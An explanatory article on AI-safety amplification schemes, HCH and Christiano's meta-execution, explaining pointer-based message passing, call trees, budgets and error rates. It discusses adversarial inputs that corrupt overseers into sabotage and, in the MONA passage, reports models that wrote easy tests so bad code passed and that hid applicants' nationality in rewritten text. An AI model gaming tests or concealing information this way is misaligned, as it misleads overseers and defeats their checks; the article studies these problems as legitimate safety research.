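# Meta-execution and pointer-based message passing in amplification schemes

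## Why a worker with a small window needs pointers

In AI safety research, amplification means building a more capable system out of many calls to a weaker agent, the worker, which may be a person or a trained model. In each call, the worker does one small step and sees only a fixed amount of text, called its window. The text that matters, such as a book, a long list or a set of records, is often far larger than the window. Several amplification schemes therefore let workers send one another pointers, which are short labels that stand for objects the worker has not opened. Meta-execution, a design by the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, goes further by using a tree of questions about a worker's situation to choose even that worker's next step.

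Amplification was originally meant for training models on tasks that are too big for any one person to demonstrate or judge, such as running the security of a large computer network. In *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018) proposed that a human expert H work with several copies of the current model X. H splits a question into parts, the copies of X answer them, and H combines the answers. If this composite, Amplifyᴴ(X), does better than X alone, X can learn from the composite's answers, and the next round starts with a better X.

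They trained neural networks this way on five small algorithmic tasks, such as finding the distance between two points in a graph of 64 points, with a hand-written program in place of the human. The networks learned almost as quickly as networks trained on the correct answers, but because a program replaced the human, the experiments don't show whether people can split up messy real questions. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025) still includes the repeated procedure, known as iterated amplification, among the main oversight techniques.

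### Amplification and HCH

*A taxonomy of approaches to capability amplification*, a review by Ought, a non-profit that studied how people can split up thinking, gives a multiplication example in which each worker is a person with 15 minutes. The first worker receives the question "What is 351 × 5019?" and asks a second worker for 300 × 5019 and a third for 50 × 5019. They return 1,505,700 and 250,950. The first worker then asks a fourth to add these numbers and 5019, receives 1,761,669, and returns it as the answer. Each helper sees only their own question, and could have split it further in the same way. The record of which worker asked which others is the call tree.

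With no limit on the number of calls, the scheme becomes HCH, short for "humans consulting HCH". In *Humans Consulting HCH*, Christiano (2018) imagines a man called Hugh with a question-answering machine. The machine answers every question exactly as Hugh would if he had the machine. So Hugh can consult a copy of himself, who can consult another copy, and so on. Christiano meant this as a precise way to specify a person's enlightened judgement, an ideal that real systems could only approximate.

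Readers of the post asked where the regress stops. If Hugh forwards every question unchanged, it never stops and nobody does any work. But if he answers the easy questions himself and breaks the hard ones into smaller ones, the tree of questions is finite and answers can be passed back up it. Christiano accepted that when the questions don't get smaller in this sense, the definition doesn't determine a single answer, and someone would have to rule out the bad ones.

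In weak HCH, the version just described, messages are plain text and a helper is gone once it has replied. Strong HCH allows messages to contain pointers and lets a worker ask the same helper further questions.

### High-bandwidth and low-bandwidth overseers

The multiplication doesn't require a tiny window, and a person can read several pages in 15 minutes. William Saunders (2018), in *Understanding Iterated Distillation and Amplification*, noticed that discussions of Christiano's work mixed two quite different pictures of the overseer, the human in the scheme. A high-bandwidth overseer has between 15 minutes and a day and reads as much of the input as that time allows. A low-bandwidth overseer may look only at inputs from a fixed, finite set, so anything larger has to pass from worker to worker unread.

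The sets of possible inputs are very small. In *Universality and Security Amplification*, Christiano feels fairly safe with 10⁸ inputs, fairly unsafe with 10³⁰, and unsure about the range between. Saunders converts this range into roughly 10 to 38 words of typical English, or 6 to 24 pixels of a picture with 16 shades of grey.

The reason for accepting this handicap is security. A worker who goes wrong at random, say on one day in a million, does little damage in a large group, because the others will almost certainly be behaving well at that moment. The greater danger is what Christiano calls an attack, a sequence of messages that reliably makes a worker stop cooperating, such as a clever argument for sabotaging the group. Ten copies of the same person who read the same argument will all fall for it, and the first to fall for it can pass it on to the rest.

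Short inputs help because people can check many of them. Christiano estimates that one person writing a query every 30 seconds, 40 hours a week, would write about 200,000 in a year, and ten people would write two million. People who deliberately look for dangerous queries might find them ten to a thousand times as often as random sampling would. By these estimates, a year's work by ten people is equivalent to testing between 20 million and 2 billion random queries, and he considers a test of 100 million easy to arrange. He reports no such search, but says he would be surprised if one found an attack on a careful overseer.

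Checking the short inputs protects the group only if long inputs really do break down into short ones, and here Christiano offers a rough piece of mathematics. Let µ(Q) be the probability that a person who tries to pick a query at random comes up with Q. The complexity of Q is then k(Q) = −log µ(Q), so that contrived queries score high. Suppose that half the time the person picks a query by first thinking of some larger query and then choosing one of the N sub-questions that would arise in answering it. For a sub-question Q′ this gives

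µ(Q′) ≥ (1/2N) · Σ µ(Qᵢ),

where the sum runs over all the larger queries Qᵢ that could have led to Q′. It follows that Q′ is simpler than its parent whenever the parent accounts for less than 1/(2N) of that sum, or in plain words, whenever nobody could easily guess the parent from the sub-question. With N = 16 the threshold is 1/32, which means that each sub-question must throw away about five bits of information about its parent. "When did A happen?", with A as a label for some event, qualifies easily. It could have come from a question about the causes of the Great Depression or from one about the consequences of the Spanish flu. Christiano says outright that this cannot be the right definition of complexity and expects a better one. Still, the direction of the argument is clear enough: a sub-question gets simpler by leaving things out, and a label is a way of leaving things out.

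A small window limits what the worker can do. Because the set of possible inputs is finite, one could record the human's response to each one and replace the human with a lookup table. Saunders argues that anyone who doubts that a very large number of calls to a lookup table could do a task should also doubt that a low-bandwidth scheme could do it. People can apply much of their knowledge only when they see the whole input at once, such as a sentence to translate, so they can't use that knowledge when the input is split into small pieces.

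Christiano was more hopeful about images. Saunders quotes his description of three rounds of a game in which two debaters argue over what a picture shows. The argument moves from "It's a cat because it has pointy ears" to a claim about two lines that meet at 60 degrees, and continues to smaller details until the judge may look at a single disputed pixel. Christiano believed the honest debater could win quite easily and inferred that amplification could classify the image, but three informal rounds are weak evidence for that.

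Saunders sees a tradeoff between the two overseers. People could build some version of the high-bandwidth scheme now, but the more copies it uses, the more likely one of them is to encounter a corrupting input and spread it. The low-bandwidth scheme might avoid this, but it first requires difficult work, above all finding a capable and safe way to split tasks into tiny pieces. He became more nervous about the whole approach, but still thought the high-bandwidth version was worth working on, because if it fails, the low-bandwidth one will too.

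### Passing by value and by reference

Some objects are too large for either kind of overseer. In the multiplication example, every message carries its own content, so the helper who works out 300 × 5019 receives the actual digits. Programmers call this passing by value. It fails for a task like sorting a million items because, as Ought points out, nobody can communicate the list to the first worker. A person who reads one item per second gets through 900 in 15 minutes and would need more than eleven days for the million. The first worker can't divide the list among helpers either, because passing it by value requires receiving it first. Sending back the sorted list would be just as impossible.

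The remedy is passing by reference: the message contains a pointer in place of the content. Ought shows this with the same multiplication. The sender marks the two numbers as sub-messages, and the next worker sees only "What is #1 * #2?" That worker can ask somebody else "Is #1 equal to 1?" without ever learning what #1 is. Or the worker can expand #2, that is, open the pointer and see one layer of what it stands for, in this case 5019. (Christiano had worked out a notation for nested messages of this kind in 2016, under the name annotated functional programming.)

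A worker with a small window can handle a four-digit number without pointers, but needs them to handle a book. In another of Ought's examples, a worker receives the instruction "Summarize the book #1". Expanding #1 reveals the first sentence, "Who is John Galt?", and a pointer #2 to the rest. Expanding #2 reveals the second sentence and a pointer #3. The instruction stays four words long however long the book is, and a worker who runs out of time can pass the latest pointer to a successor with notes on the story so far.

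The number of steps a worker needs to find a sentence depends on how the data are structured. If a book of 10,000 sentences is stored as a chain, a worker who wants the last sentence has to go through all the earlier ones in order. If the book is stored as a tree with ten pointers at every branch, the worker can reach any sentence in four choices. Christiano and colleagues describe a similar approach to a hundred-page design document. The human looks at small parts of it as needed and splits the question until each piece depends on a few isolated facts.

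Ought adds a rule that workers can create new objects but never alter existing ones, so a pointer refers to the same content wherever it appears. The rule is meant to keep the worker's duty as simple as returning whatever is most helpful to whoever asked. If workers could change shared objects, a change might affect a distant part of the tree in ways that nobody nearby could see, and it would be much less clear how a worker should behave.

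Strong HCH adds pointers to workers as well as pointers to data. In Ought's notation, someone who asks worker @1 for the size of a football field gets back an answer and a new pointer, @2, to the same worker after that exchange. A question about soccer fields can then go to @2, who remembers the first question, or to @1, who does not. Because a real person's state cannot be saved, Ought instead saves the written workspace and gives it to whoever is free, accepting the loss of anything the earlier person had in mind but did not write down.

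A pointer may stand for something that does not exist yet, because under lazy evaluation the system computes an object only when somebody expands the pointer to it. Suppose a worker who wants to know how many dimes fill a bathtub asks for five ways to approach the problem and receives a pointer to the list. If later workers open only the first entry, nobody has to write the other four. Ought mentions that this could save human labour. Lazy evaluation can also cause delays, because work that could have started early doesn't start until somebody asks for the result.

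### Tree size, depth and coordination overhead

Pointers remove the limit on how large an object the workers can handle together, but reading the object still takes work. The simplest measure of that work is tree size, the total number of calls in the call tree. Computing 351 × 5019 took four calls, counting the original question as one.

Depth is the number of calls in the longest chain in which each call must wait for the one before it. In the multiplication, the two products can be computed in parallel, the addition needs both products, and the final answer needs the sum, so the depth is three. Depth sets the minimum latency, the time from the question to the final answer. Extra workers can reduce latency towards that minimum, but not below it.

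The total work in a tree can far exceed the time it takes to return an answer. A reader of *Humans Consulting HCH* asked what the scheme could do with ten levels, ten queries per person and one day of thinking each. Such a tree contains about 1.1 billion calls, or some three million years of work for one person. The answer can arrive after ten days if everybody sends all ten queries at once, but it takes the full three million years if everybody waits for each reply before sending the next query. Christiano guessed that a tree of this size could go from no calculus to general relativity, at least if its workers could use pointers, though he added that it was hard to know and that most people were less optimistic. The reader was not persuaded, since a day is too short even to become fluent in calculus.

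Much of the work in a large tree may be repeated. Another reader of the same post observed that workers on separate branches might unknowingly prove the same lemma thousands of times. Memoization avoids some of this repetition by storing the answer to each call and reusing it when the same call comes up again. Pointers make memoization more effective because a worker who never opened #1 would have responded the same way whatever it contained, so the stored response can be reused for any value of #1. Ought limits the size of the tree by giving each call a budget. A worker who asks a sub-question decides how much of that budget to give the helper and gets back whatever the helper doesn't use.

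Coordination overhead is the work of splitting, describing, handing over and recombining tasks, rather than doing them. One person with a pencil could multiply 351 by 5019 faster than a group that divided up the problem. The overhead grows when the workers are real people who have to wait for replies. Stopping the clock while they wait would give them extra time to think, which defeats the point of the time limit, so Ought prefers to bring in a new worker after every sub-question. Each new worker then has to reconstruct the context from the notes in the workspace. A coordination mistake, such as a bad split near the top of the tree, can also spoil the final answer even when everyone further down does their part correctly.

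## Annotated functional programming, the first design

Christiano first worked out messages with pointers while thinking about how to train neural networks to run algorithms. Researchers at the time usually trained such networks by checking only the final output. In *Approval-directed algorithm learning* (February 2016), Christiano wanted an overseer to approve or reject each step, which requires programs whose individual steps make sense by themselves. A functional program computes by evaluating expressions and never changes an existing value. In Christiano's version, which he called annotated functional programming, every value also carries an English description.

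### Terms, views and constructors

The data in this model are terms. A term is a sentence template whose slots hold pointers to other terms. For example, if the first slot in "the list with first element _ and remaining elements _" points to the number 4 and the second points to a shorter list, the term is a list that starts with 4. Some templates, such as "the empty list", have no slots, so a chain of pointers ends when it reaches one of them.

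The worker sees a view, which is the same sentence with a numbered token in each slot, such as "the list with first element #2 and remaining elements #3".

Two slots show the same token exactly when they hold the same pointer. If two different pointers could both appear as #3, the question "What is the length of #3?" would be ambiguous. If one pointer could appear as #3 in one sentence and #5 in another, a worker who read "Ann is the mother of #3" and "#5 lives in Paris" couldn't tell that both were about the same person. The rule lets the worker follow how objects are related without opening them. Tokens depend on pointers, not contents, so two lists built separately from the same items may have different tokens, and a worker who needs to know whether they are equal has to ask.

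To write something new, the worker uses a constructor, a sentence whose slots contain either visible tokens or further sentences in brackets. For example, "The list with first element #2 and remaining elements (the empty list)" is a constructor for a one-item list. The system creates the new terms and replaces the tokens with the real pointers. Christiano's prototype interpreter *dwimmer* accepts nested expressions like this, so a user can describe a list inside a question about that list.

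### The program state and the five actions

At any moment the program state consists of one question and five to seven registers. A register is a place that can hold one term, and the worker sees the views of the question and of every register in use. The worker then chooses one of five actions:

- **No-op** leaves everything as it is.
- **Clear** empties a register.
- **Examine** expands a pointer and puts the term behind it in a register.
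- **Query** sends a new question to a fresh call with empty registers, and puts the answer in one of the asker's registers.
- **Return** ends the call and sends an answer to whoever asked.

Because there are so few registers, the worker has to decide what to keep. After clearing the only register that showed #3, the worker can no longer refer to #3.

A query keeps the helper's work out of the asker's window. *Recursive Models for Long-Horizon Reasoning* (2026) describes a close counterpart for language models, in which a call opens an isolated context for a subtask and a return passes back only the final answer. In Christiano's code repository *alba*, the commands "view", "ask" and "reply" correspond to examine, query and return. A pointer shown to the asker as #1 may have a different number in the helper's view, so workers can't agree on a private meaning for the numbers.

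### The length of a three-item list

Christiano's example is finding the length of a list. The table shows a run on the list 4, 7, 9. In every row the question is "What is the length of #1?", and the second column gives what #1 stands for, which the worker can't see.

| Step | List behind #1 | Register 1 | Register 2 | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4, 7, 9 | empty | empty | Examine #1 |
| 2 | 4, 7, 9 | the list with first element #2 and remaining elements #3 | empty | Query "What is the length of #3?" |
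| 3 | 7, 9 | empty | empty | Examine #1 |
| 4 | 7, 9 | the list with first element #2 and remaining elements #3 | empty | Query "What is the length of #3?" |
| 5 | 9 | empty | empty | Examine #1 |
| 6 | 9 | the list with first element #2 and remaining elements #3 | empty | Query "What is the length of #3?" |
| 7 | no items | empty | empty | Examine #1 |
| 8 | no items | the empty list | empty | Return "0" |
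| 9 | 9 | the list with first element #2 and remaining elements #3 | 0 | Return "1" |
| 10 | 7, 9 | the list with first element #2 and remaining elements #3 | 1 | Return "2" |
| 11 | 4, 7, 9 | the list with first element #2 and remaining elements #3 | 2 | Return "3" |

The run takes eleven steps and three nested questions, or four calls counting the original one. A list of n items takes 3n + 2 steps and n nested questions. No worker opens #2, so the items could just as well be three books.

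The worker sees one text in steps 1, 3, 5 and 7 and another in steps 2, 4 and 6, so the whole run contains only six different situations. Because *alba* includes memoization, a person would need to make only six decisions to count this list, and then none to count another list of three items.

The steps could be even smaller. The workers in steps 9 to 11 add one in their heads, but each could instead ask a helper "What is one more than (2)?", with the appropriate number in the brackets. If each helper examines the number and returns the sum, the run grows to 20 steps and six nested questions.

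The same few actions are enough for any functional program because they cover the three things such a program does. Constructors build data, examine reveals what form a piece of data has, and a query applies a function to it. A function can itself be a term, such as "the function that adds #1 to its input", and a worker can ask for the result of applying it to #2. If a calculation needs more values than there are registers, the worker can bundle several into one term, such as "the pair of #1 and #2", and unpack them later. The worker's rule for finding a list's length serves as the program's source code: if the list is empty, return 0, and otherwise return one more than the length of the rest.

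### When correct steps give a correct answer

Christiano's central claim is that if every step is correct, the final answer is correct too. In the example, the worker in step 8 correctly answers that the empty list has length 0. The worker in step 9 returns 1, which is correct if the 0 was, and the same reasoning applies at each level up to the original question. An overseer can check a step by looking at one state and judging whether the chosen action is a sensible response to what its sentences mean, so nobody has to understand the whole computation.

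The argument assumes that the computation ends. A worker asked "What is the length of #1?" could ask a helper the same question about the same list. That question is relevant, and the worker would return the right number if a reply ever came. So a correct step must also make progress, which here means passing on a shorter list.

Cai, Shin and Song (2017), in *Making Neural Programming Architectures Generalize via Recursion*, showed that checking a neural network's steps can prove it correct on small algorithms. Their network runs a program by calling subprograms and moving pointers over a scratch-pad, and its internal memory resets at every call. They trained it on step-by-step examples of programs that call themselves. The addition program, for instance, adds one column of digits and then calls itself on the next. As a result, only a limited number of situations can arise within a call,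 however long the input is. They worked out these situations and tested the network on inputs that covered all of them, which proved that it would add numbers of any length correctly.

They proved the same for quicksort, topological sort and a variant of bubble sort. After training on arrays of at most two items, the recursive bubble sort sorted every test array correctly, including arrays of 90 items. The non-recursive version, which doesn't call itself, sorted only 6.7% of three-item arrays correctly and no eight-item arrays. But Cai and colleagues supplied the recursive procedure in the training examples, and they acknowledge that the list of cases could be infinite for inputs such as handwritten digits or speech. English sentences pose the same difficulty, so an overseer of Christiano's scheme could check a sample of steps but couldn't prove them all correct.

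Even a rare mistake matters in a long run. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) relates the accuracy of single steps to the length of task a model can finish. Suppose that a worker gets each step right with probability p, independently of the others, and that one mistake ruins the answer. The chance of getting through H steps is then pᴴ, so a success rate of s allows

H = ln s / ln p

steps. With p = 0.99, a worker has about an even chance of finishing 68 steps, which by the procedure above is enough to count 22 items. With p = 0.999 the figures rise to 692 steps and 230 items. Real language models depart from these assumptions, because their accuracy changes over a long task and they sometimes correct themselves. *LEAD* (2026) likewise reports that accuracy falls rapidly over long sequences even when each step is simple, and that splitting up the task is necessary for stable performance.

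In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) avoided the problem by voting on every step. Their task was the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves a stack of disks between three pegs without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks it takes 2²⁰ − 1 moves, or just over a million. Each call to a small language model, GPT-4.1 mini, received the strategy, the current position and the previous move, and had to produce one move and the resulting position. The system repeated each call until one answer was three votes ahead of any other, and it completed the puzzle without error.

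If wrong votes are independent and all go to the same rival answer, the correct answer wins a vote with a required lead of k with probability

1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ).

For p = 0.999 and k = 3, that is about one wrong decision in a billion. The votes must be independent, because extra votes don't help with a step that the model reliably gets wrong. Meyerson and colleagues found that very long or badly formatted answers often coincided with shared mistakes, so they discarded such answers and tried again, though one step still took 18 rounds of voting.

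This is good evidence that voting can keep a long chain of small steps correct. It's weaker evidence for Christiano's design as a whole, because the researchers supplied the strategy and the whole position fitted into each call. Voting was also easy because the answers had to match exactly, but two workers who returned "the empty list" and "a list with no items" would have counted as disagreeing, although both were right.

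### Why "memory location 1724" fails the test

An ordinary computer program can store values in numbered memory locations and overwrite them later. Christiano objects that nobody can judge a step such as writing a value to "memory location 1724" on its own, because whether it is correct depends on what the rest of the program uses that location for.

The objection is especially strong when a network develops its own way of using memory. *Neural Random-Access Machines* (Kurach, Andrychowicz and Sutskever, 2015) describes a network that learns to read and write numbered memory cells. The value in a cell may be an ordinary number or a pointer to another cell, and the network learns how to use it only from examples of inputs and final outputs. So a 7 in some cell might be an item from a list or the address of the next item. To judge whether writing the 7 was right, an overseer would first have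 to work out the convention that network had learned, which more training could change.

In Christiano's model, the state gets its meaning from English, which existed before the program. A worker who sees "the list with first element #2 and remaining elements #3" only has to answer the question accurately, without knowing which call created the list or who will use it next. This works to the extent that workers understand the sentences in the same way. If one worker counts a repeated item twice and another counts it once, the final length can be wrong even if both read the wording reasonably.

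Checking is sometimes possible even when a program overwrites memory. The bubble sort that Cai and colleagues verified swaps items in place, but they had a correct reference program that determined what every change should be. An open-ended question in English usually has no such program to compare with.

When an overseer can judge steps one at a time, an agent can also be trained to choose each step for its immediate reward. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) trained agents this way in *MONA*, with rewards that could include an overseer's view of how useful an action would be later. They cite Christiano's earlier work on approval-directed agents as having a similar aim. In one experiment, a language model wrote tests for a programming task and then wrote code that was rewarded for passing those tests. Ordinary reinforcement learning taught the model to write easy tests that bad code could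 pass. When the researchers rewarded the two steps separately, the model earned less measured reward but wrote code that did better on independent tests.

The benefit depended on judging an action without looking at its results. In another experiment, a model rewrote loan applications to leave out the applicant's nationality, then decided on the loans from the rewritten text. When approval for a rewrite came from simulating the loan decision that would follow, the model again learned to hide the nationality in its wording. Even when approval ignores results, approving single steps can't stop a worker from returning one persuasive wrong answer, and it may rule out good strategies that the overseer doesn't understand.

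### What each step still requires

Christiano conceded that the individual steps remain difficult. Each step still maps several sentences to several sentences, since the worker has to read the question and the registers and may have to write a new question or answer. The controller in Kurach and colleagues' network had far less to handle at each step, receiving only one number per register, the probability that the register contained zero. After training, when those probabilities had become yes-or-no values, 20 registers allowed about a million different inputs, few enough to compute every response in advance.

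If the question and six registers could each show any of only 1,000 sentences, there would be 10²¹ possible states, far more than the 10⁸ inputs that Christiano later considered fairly safe, and no overseer could inspect them all. Memorizing responses works for the list because the same few views recur, but most questions would need a worker who can understand sentences they haven't seen before. That was difficult for neural networks in 2016. By 2025, the small model that Meyerson and colleagues used could read a strategy and a puzzle position and write the next move with an error rate of roughly one in a thousand.

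## Meta-execution: choosing each step through a further tree of questions

A worker in annotated functional programming reads a question and a few registers and picks an action. Sometimes that choice is too hard to make well in one small step, or the description of the situation is too long for one window. Meta-execution gives the choice to other workers, who receive a pointer to the situation and ask one another questions about it until they can say what somebody in that situation should do.

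Christiano sums up the scheme as annotated functional programming plus strong HCH plus a level of indirection. Annotated functional programming provides messages that contain pointers, and strong HCH provides helpers whom a worker can consult again. With the level of indirection, workers answer "what should an agent do in situation X?" with X represented by a pointer, so nobody has to face X directly. Christiano starts with an efficient agent A that competently pursues some values. He wants to use copies of A to build Meta(A), a more powerful and robust agent with the same values.

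He first published the idea on Medium in the autumn of 2016. *My recent posts*, his roundup of a month's writing there, lists it with his essay on security amplification, which came out on 26 October 2016, so the two appeared within about a month of each other. The AI Alignment Forum scheduled a reprint for February 2019, which can make the idea look newer than it is. In the roundup, he called meta-execution his leading contender for amplification but said it was "totally unclear" how well it could work.

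### Messages that point to messages and to workers

Everything in the scheme is made of messages. As before, #1 stands for another message, and @1 stands for a worker, together with everything they have read and written so far. Ought gives the example "Let @2 and @3 debate question #1", which someone can send without reading the question.

A pointer to a worker can carry a standard of judgement from one part of the tree to another. Suppose #1 is a list of three parcels and @2 is a worker who has read the postal rates. Another worker receives the question "Which item in #1 is smallest, according to @2?" They look at #1 and see a first item, #3, and the rest of the list, #4. They ask a new worker the same question about #4 and get the reply #5. Then they ask @2 which of #3 and #5 is larger, and answer with the other one. @2 makes two comparisons for three parcels, and n − 1 for n parcels. The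 workers who run the search never open a parcel, and they don't need to know whether "smallest" means lightest or cheapest to post.

### The four operations

Every run begins with the same question, "What should an agent in state #1 do after receiving input #2?" The agent is the whole system as an outsider would see it. #1 holds whatever the system remembers, and #2 holds the latest input, perhaps a line from a user. The first worker sees only the question and its two labels.

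From there a worker can do four things:

- look at a message by choosing its pointer
- spawn a new worker and receive a pointer to them
- send a message to a worker and see the reply
- reply, which ends the call and returns a message to whoever asked.

Since nobody inside the tree asked the first worker anything, that worker's reply determines what the whole system does.

Christiano's code for the scheme, published under the username paulfchristiano, combines spawning and sending in a single command, "ask". A variant, "ask@", sends a message to an earlier helper, so a confused worker can ask "what do you mean?" The "reflect" command gives workers a pointer to themselves that they can include in messages. The code doesn't let workers type plain numbers, because it is too easy to type 3 when they mean #3.

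Unlike the earlier design with its handful of registers, this one has no command for clearing anything. Each look and each reply adds text to what the worker can see. To stay within a small window, a worker therefore has to hand the rest of the job to a fresh helper before the window fills up.

### From the final message to an action

The first worker's reply is still a message in English, possibly with pointers in it, and a computer program has to carry it out. The program can't interpret English, so it sends the workers narrower questions until their answers need no interpretation.

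The program first asks what string of characters the agent should output. The answer may be another message containing pointers, so the program next asks for the first character and for the rest of the string. The character may also come back as a description, so the program asks for its ASCII code, the number computers use to store it. Even that number could come back as "one more than #6", so the program then asks whether it is zero and, if not, whether it is even.

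The letter K, for example, has the code 75. The workers say that 75 is not zero and not even. The program can then ask for half the number, rounded down, and repeat the two questions for 37, 18, 9, 4, 2 and 1 until it reaches zero. The answers about evenness spell out 75 in binary, 1001011. This takes 15 yes-or-no questions for K and 30 for the output "OK". The program itself only has to recognise the replies "yes" and "no", and it asks again if it gets anything else.

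The program also asks what state the agent should end up in. It accepts this reply with any pointers left in place, because only workers will read the state. The program stores the reply and makes #1 point to it when the next input arrives.

### Why nothing is ever changed

The rule against altering existing objects also applies to the workers. Christiano assumes that A is a program that the system can save and copy at any point, so a worker's state from before a question is still available after the worker answers it.

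As Ought points out, this means that spawning a worker doesn't create a new one. The command returns a pointer to the same worker every time, the one who hasn't read anything yet. The rule also helps with the parcels, because if every comparison goes to the original @2, an odd pair early in the search can't influence @2's judgement of a later pair, and several branches can consult @2 at once.

Christiano argues against changeable data because the workers would need conventions they have no way of sharing. As with "memory location 1724", whether a change is correct depends on how others use the data. For example, two workers might share a list of tasks. One tells a helper to do the third item, and just afterwards the other sorts the list by urgency. The helper then does the wrong task, although everyone acted reasonably on what they could see.

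A convention about who may reorder shared lists would prevent this, but the workers are all copies of A, so they would have to know the convention from the start, and it would have to suit every task the system might face. If data can't be modified, the only rule they need is to give whoever asked an accurate and helpful answer. Christiano knew of no other model of computation with such a simple rule, and he invited readers to suggest one.

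The outside world does change, and a message can't be taken back once a user has read it. Ought considers a pointer, &1, that nobody can copy. A worker who passes it to a helper loses it, and sending a message to it uses it up and returns &2 for the next message. Alternatively, the system can start a new tree for each turn of the conversation, with the transcript so far behind one pointer and the saved state behind another. Christiano's opening question takes this form. Nothing changes within each tree, but rerunning the whole tree for each turn is wasteful, so Ought suggests keeping the old tree and redoing only the parts that depended on the new observations.

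### Spelling out a situation behind pointers

Ought explains indirection by starting with any mechanism M that solves tasks through calls to a human H, and calls the combination MH. Given the task "Read this book and tell me why x did y", MH shows H a series of situations, and H picks an action in each. Meta-execution replaces H with MH, which gives MMH. Whenever the outer M needs an action, the system hides the situation behind a pointer and gives MH a new task: "What action should we take in context #1?" Humans still make every lowest-level choice, but each choice is now about how to work out what somebody else should do.

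The situation can be hidden down to its letters. Opening Ought's example a piece at a time looks like this:

| Pointer | What the worker sees | What the workers can conclude |
|---|---|---|
| #1 | The question that starts with word #2 and continues with words #3 | Somebody has asked a question |
| #2 | The word that starts with letter #4 and continues with letters #5 | Nothing yet about which word it is |
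| #4 | R | The word starts with R |
| #5 | The list that starts with letter #6 and continues with letters #7 | There is at least one more letter |
| #6 | e | The word starts with "Re" |

If each list ends with "the empty list", reading "Read" to the end takes nine views: one for the word, four for its letters and four for what remains after each letter. Reading all ten words of the task takes 79 views. The workers can divide these views. One helper can open the letters of a word and reply with its meaning, so the worker who asked never sees the spelling.

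They can often leave most of the text closed. To decide that the next action is to open the book, they only need to know that the question concerns an unopened book. This decision is right for any book and any x and y, so memoization lets the system reuse it.

Counting the items in a list shows how meta-execution turns one step into several. In the earlier design, a worker read "What is the length of #1?" and examined the list. In meta-execution, the worker receives a pointer to that question instead of its text. The worker might ask one helper what kind of question the context contains and learn that it is about the length of a list. A second helper might report that nobody has opened the list yet. The worker then replies "open the list". Even if each helper needs only one call, choosing this step takes three calls instead of one.

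### What each level costs

A task of N steps takes N calls if one worker chooses each step, or Nm calls if a tree of m calls chooses each step. A second level of indirection replaces each of those calls with another tree of m calls, which gives Nm², and k levels give Nmᵏ. The table uses N = 1,000 and m = 50, and assumes half a minute of work per call, a 40-hour week and a 2,000-hour year.

| Levels of indirection | Calls | With N = 1,000 and m = 50 | Total work |
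|---|---|---|---|
| None | N | 1,000 | about 8 hours |
| One | Nm | 50,000 | about 10 weeks |
| Two | Nm² | 2,500,000 | about 10 years |

Fifty calls per step is a plausible assumption, given that reading a ten-word task letter by letter takes 79 views. In Christiano's version, a system that receives one input and acts once uses one tree of questions. The number of calls multiplies when that whole system serves as the worker in a longer computation.

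Indirection also adds depth. If the 1,000 steps must follow one another and the longest chain in each tree is ten calls, one level of indirection requires 10,000 calls in a row and two levels require 100,000. At half a minute per call, two levels would take about five weeks of nonstop work, however many workers are available.

More calls also mean more chances for error. By the earlier formula pᴴ, with p = 0.999, a run of 1,000 calls succeeds 37% of the time, but a run of 50,000 succeeds about twice in 10²² attempts. The formula overstates the risk for a real tree, where some mistakes do no harm, but Ought also concludes that an amplification scheme has to improve reliability along with capability. Christiano treats reliability as a separate problem, and *My recent posts* mentions that he had added ensembling, which combines several copies' answers, to his code to improve it.

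He had two ways of keeping the number of calls down. The first is to break messages up gradually instead of going straight to letters. Workers can first receive a thousand-word message as whole sentences, and a later round of amplification can split the handling of sentences into words. The second is to train a model between rounds to imitate the whole tree, so that choosing a step again takes a single call. This training keeps the number of calls manageable when it would otherwise grow exponentially with the number of rounds, but any error in the imitation carries over into the next round.

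There is little evidence about how large m would be for an interesting task. Christiano experimented with meta-execution in his interpreter *dwimmer* and became more optimistic about it, though he was unsure whether it was a practical way to automate programming in the near future. He still considered it an open question whether meta-execution could work at all. The instructions by paulfchristiano describe the surrounding training scheme as theoretical, with "deal-breaking problems" that would make it unsafe to use with powerful AI. A version that memorises a person's choices does run, but it is apparently hard to get it to do anything.

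### Budgets

A tree that multiplies like this needs a limit. In Christiano's version, the first worker receives a budget of, say, 10⁹ operations. Looking at a message uses one operation, and so does sending one. As before, a helper receives a share of the asker's budget and can return what is left. A worker who has run out must reply at once, though the reply can request more and explain how the budget was used.

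Suppose a worker has 100 operations. Looking at the question uses one, leaving 99. Sending a message to a helper uses one more, and giving the helper 40 leaves the worker with 58. If the helper uses 25 and returns 15, the worker is back up to 73, and together they have used 27.

Since workers cannot create new operations, the whole tree can never use more than the first worker received. This also prevents the endless forwarding that troubled readers of HCH, because passing on a question unchanged shrinks the available budget by at least one, so some worker eventually has to reply. With N = 1,000 and m = 50, three levels of indirection need 125 million calls, which could fit within 10⁹ operations if each call used only a few. Four levels need 6.25 billion calls, which exceeds that limit.

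The difficult part is deciding how much to give a helper. A worker who asks for the length of #1 without opening it can't tell whether the list has three items or a million. If the budget is too small, the helper runs out and the worker may have to pay for a second attempt. If it is too large, a confused helper can waste most of it. (Budgets also make it harder to reuse stored answers.)

### What is left without the indirection

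The main reason to accept these drawbacks is security. No single worker sees the whole of an attack, such as a clever argument for sabotage. Workers see small parts of it and build their own representation of what it means, so an attacker would have to find an input that still does damage after they have taken it apart. Christiano thought this plausible, but admitted that even if meta-execution worked, it would be hard to tell whether it had made the system more secure. He later added that meta-execution clearly couldn't solve the problem alone, though he still found the basic approach plausible. Another forum writer objected that a bureaucracy of well-behaved agents won't necessarily behave well itself.

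Some readers were confused about what each part of the scheme contributes. In *What does "meta-execution without indirection" look like?*, Donovan guessed that without the indirection, the tree would start with the actual question instead of the general question of what an agent should do. He also suggested that HCH and annotated functional programming mainly provide capability and that indirection mainly provides security.

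The code supports his first guess. It defines meta-execution as Meta(HCH(A)), and one can remove the outer Meta. HCH(A) alone takes a message and returns a message. It still has pointers, fresh helpers and repeat consultations, so its workers can handle a book or a long list that none of them could read. Without Meta, they lose the general opening question with its saved state and the step that turns the final message into characters.

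Donovan's split between capability and security is roughly right, but pointers provide some protection even without indirection. A worker who reads "What is #1 * #2?" can't be harmed by the numbers if the pointers stay closed. However, the sender decides what to put behind a pointer, and the rest of the question arrives as plain text. With indirection, the question itself is behind a pointer, so the worker at the top doesn't have to trust the sender to choose well.

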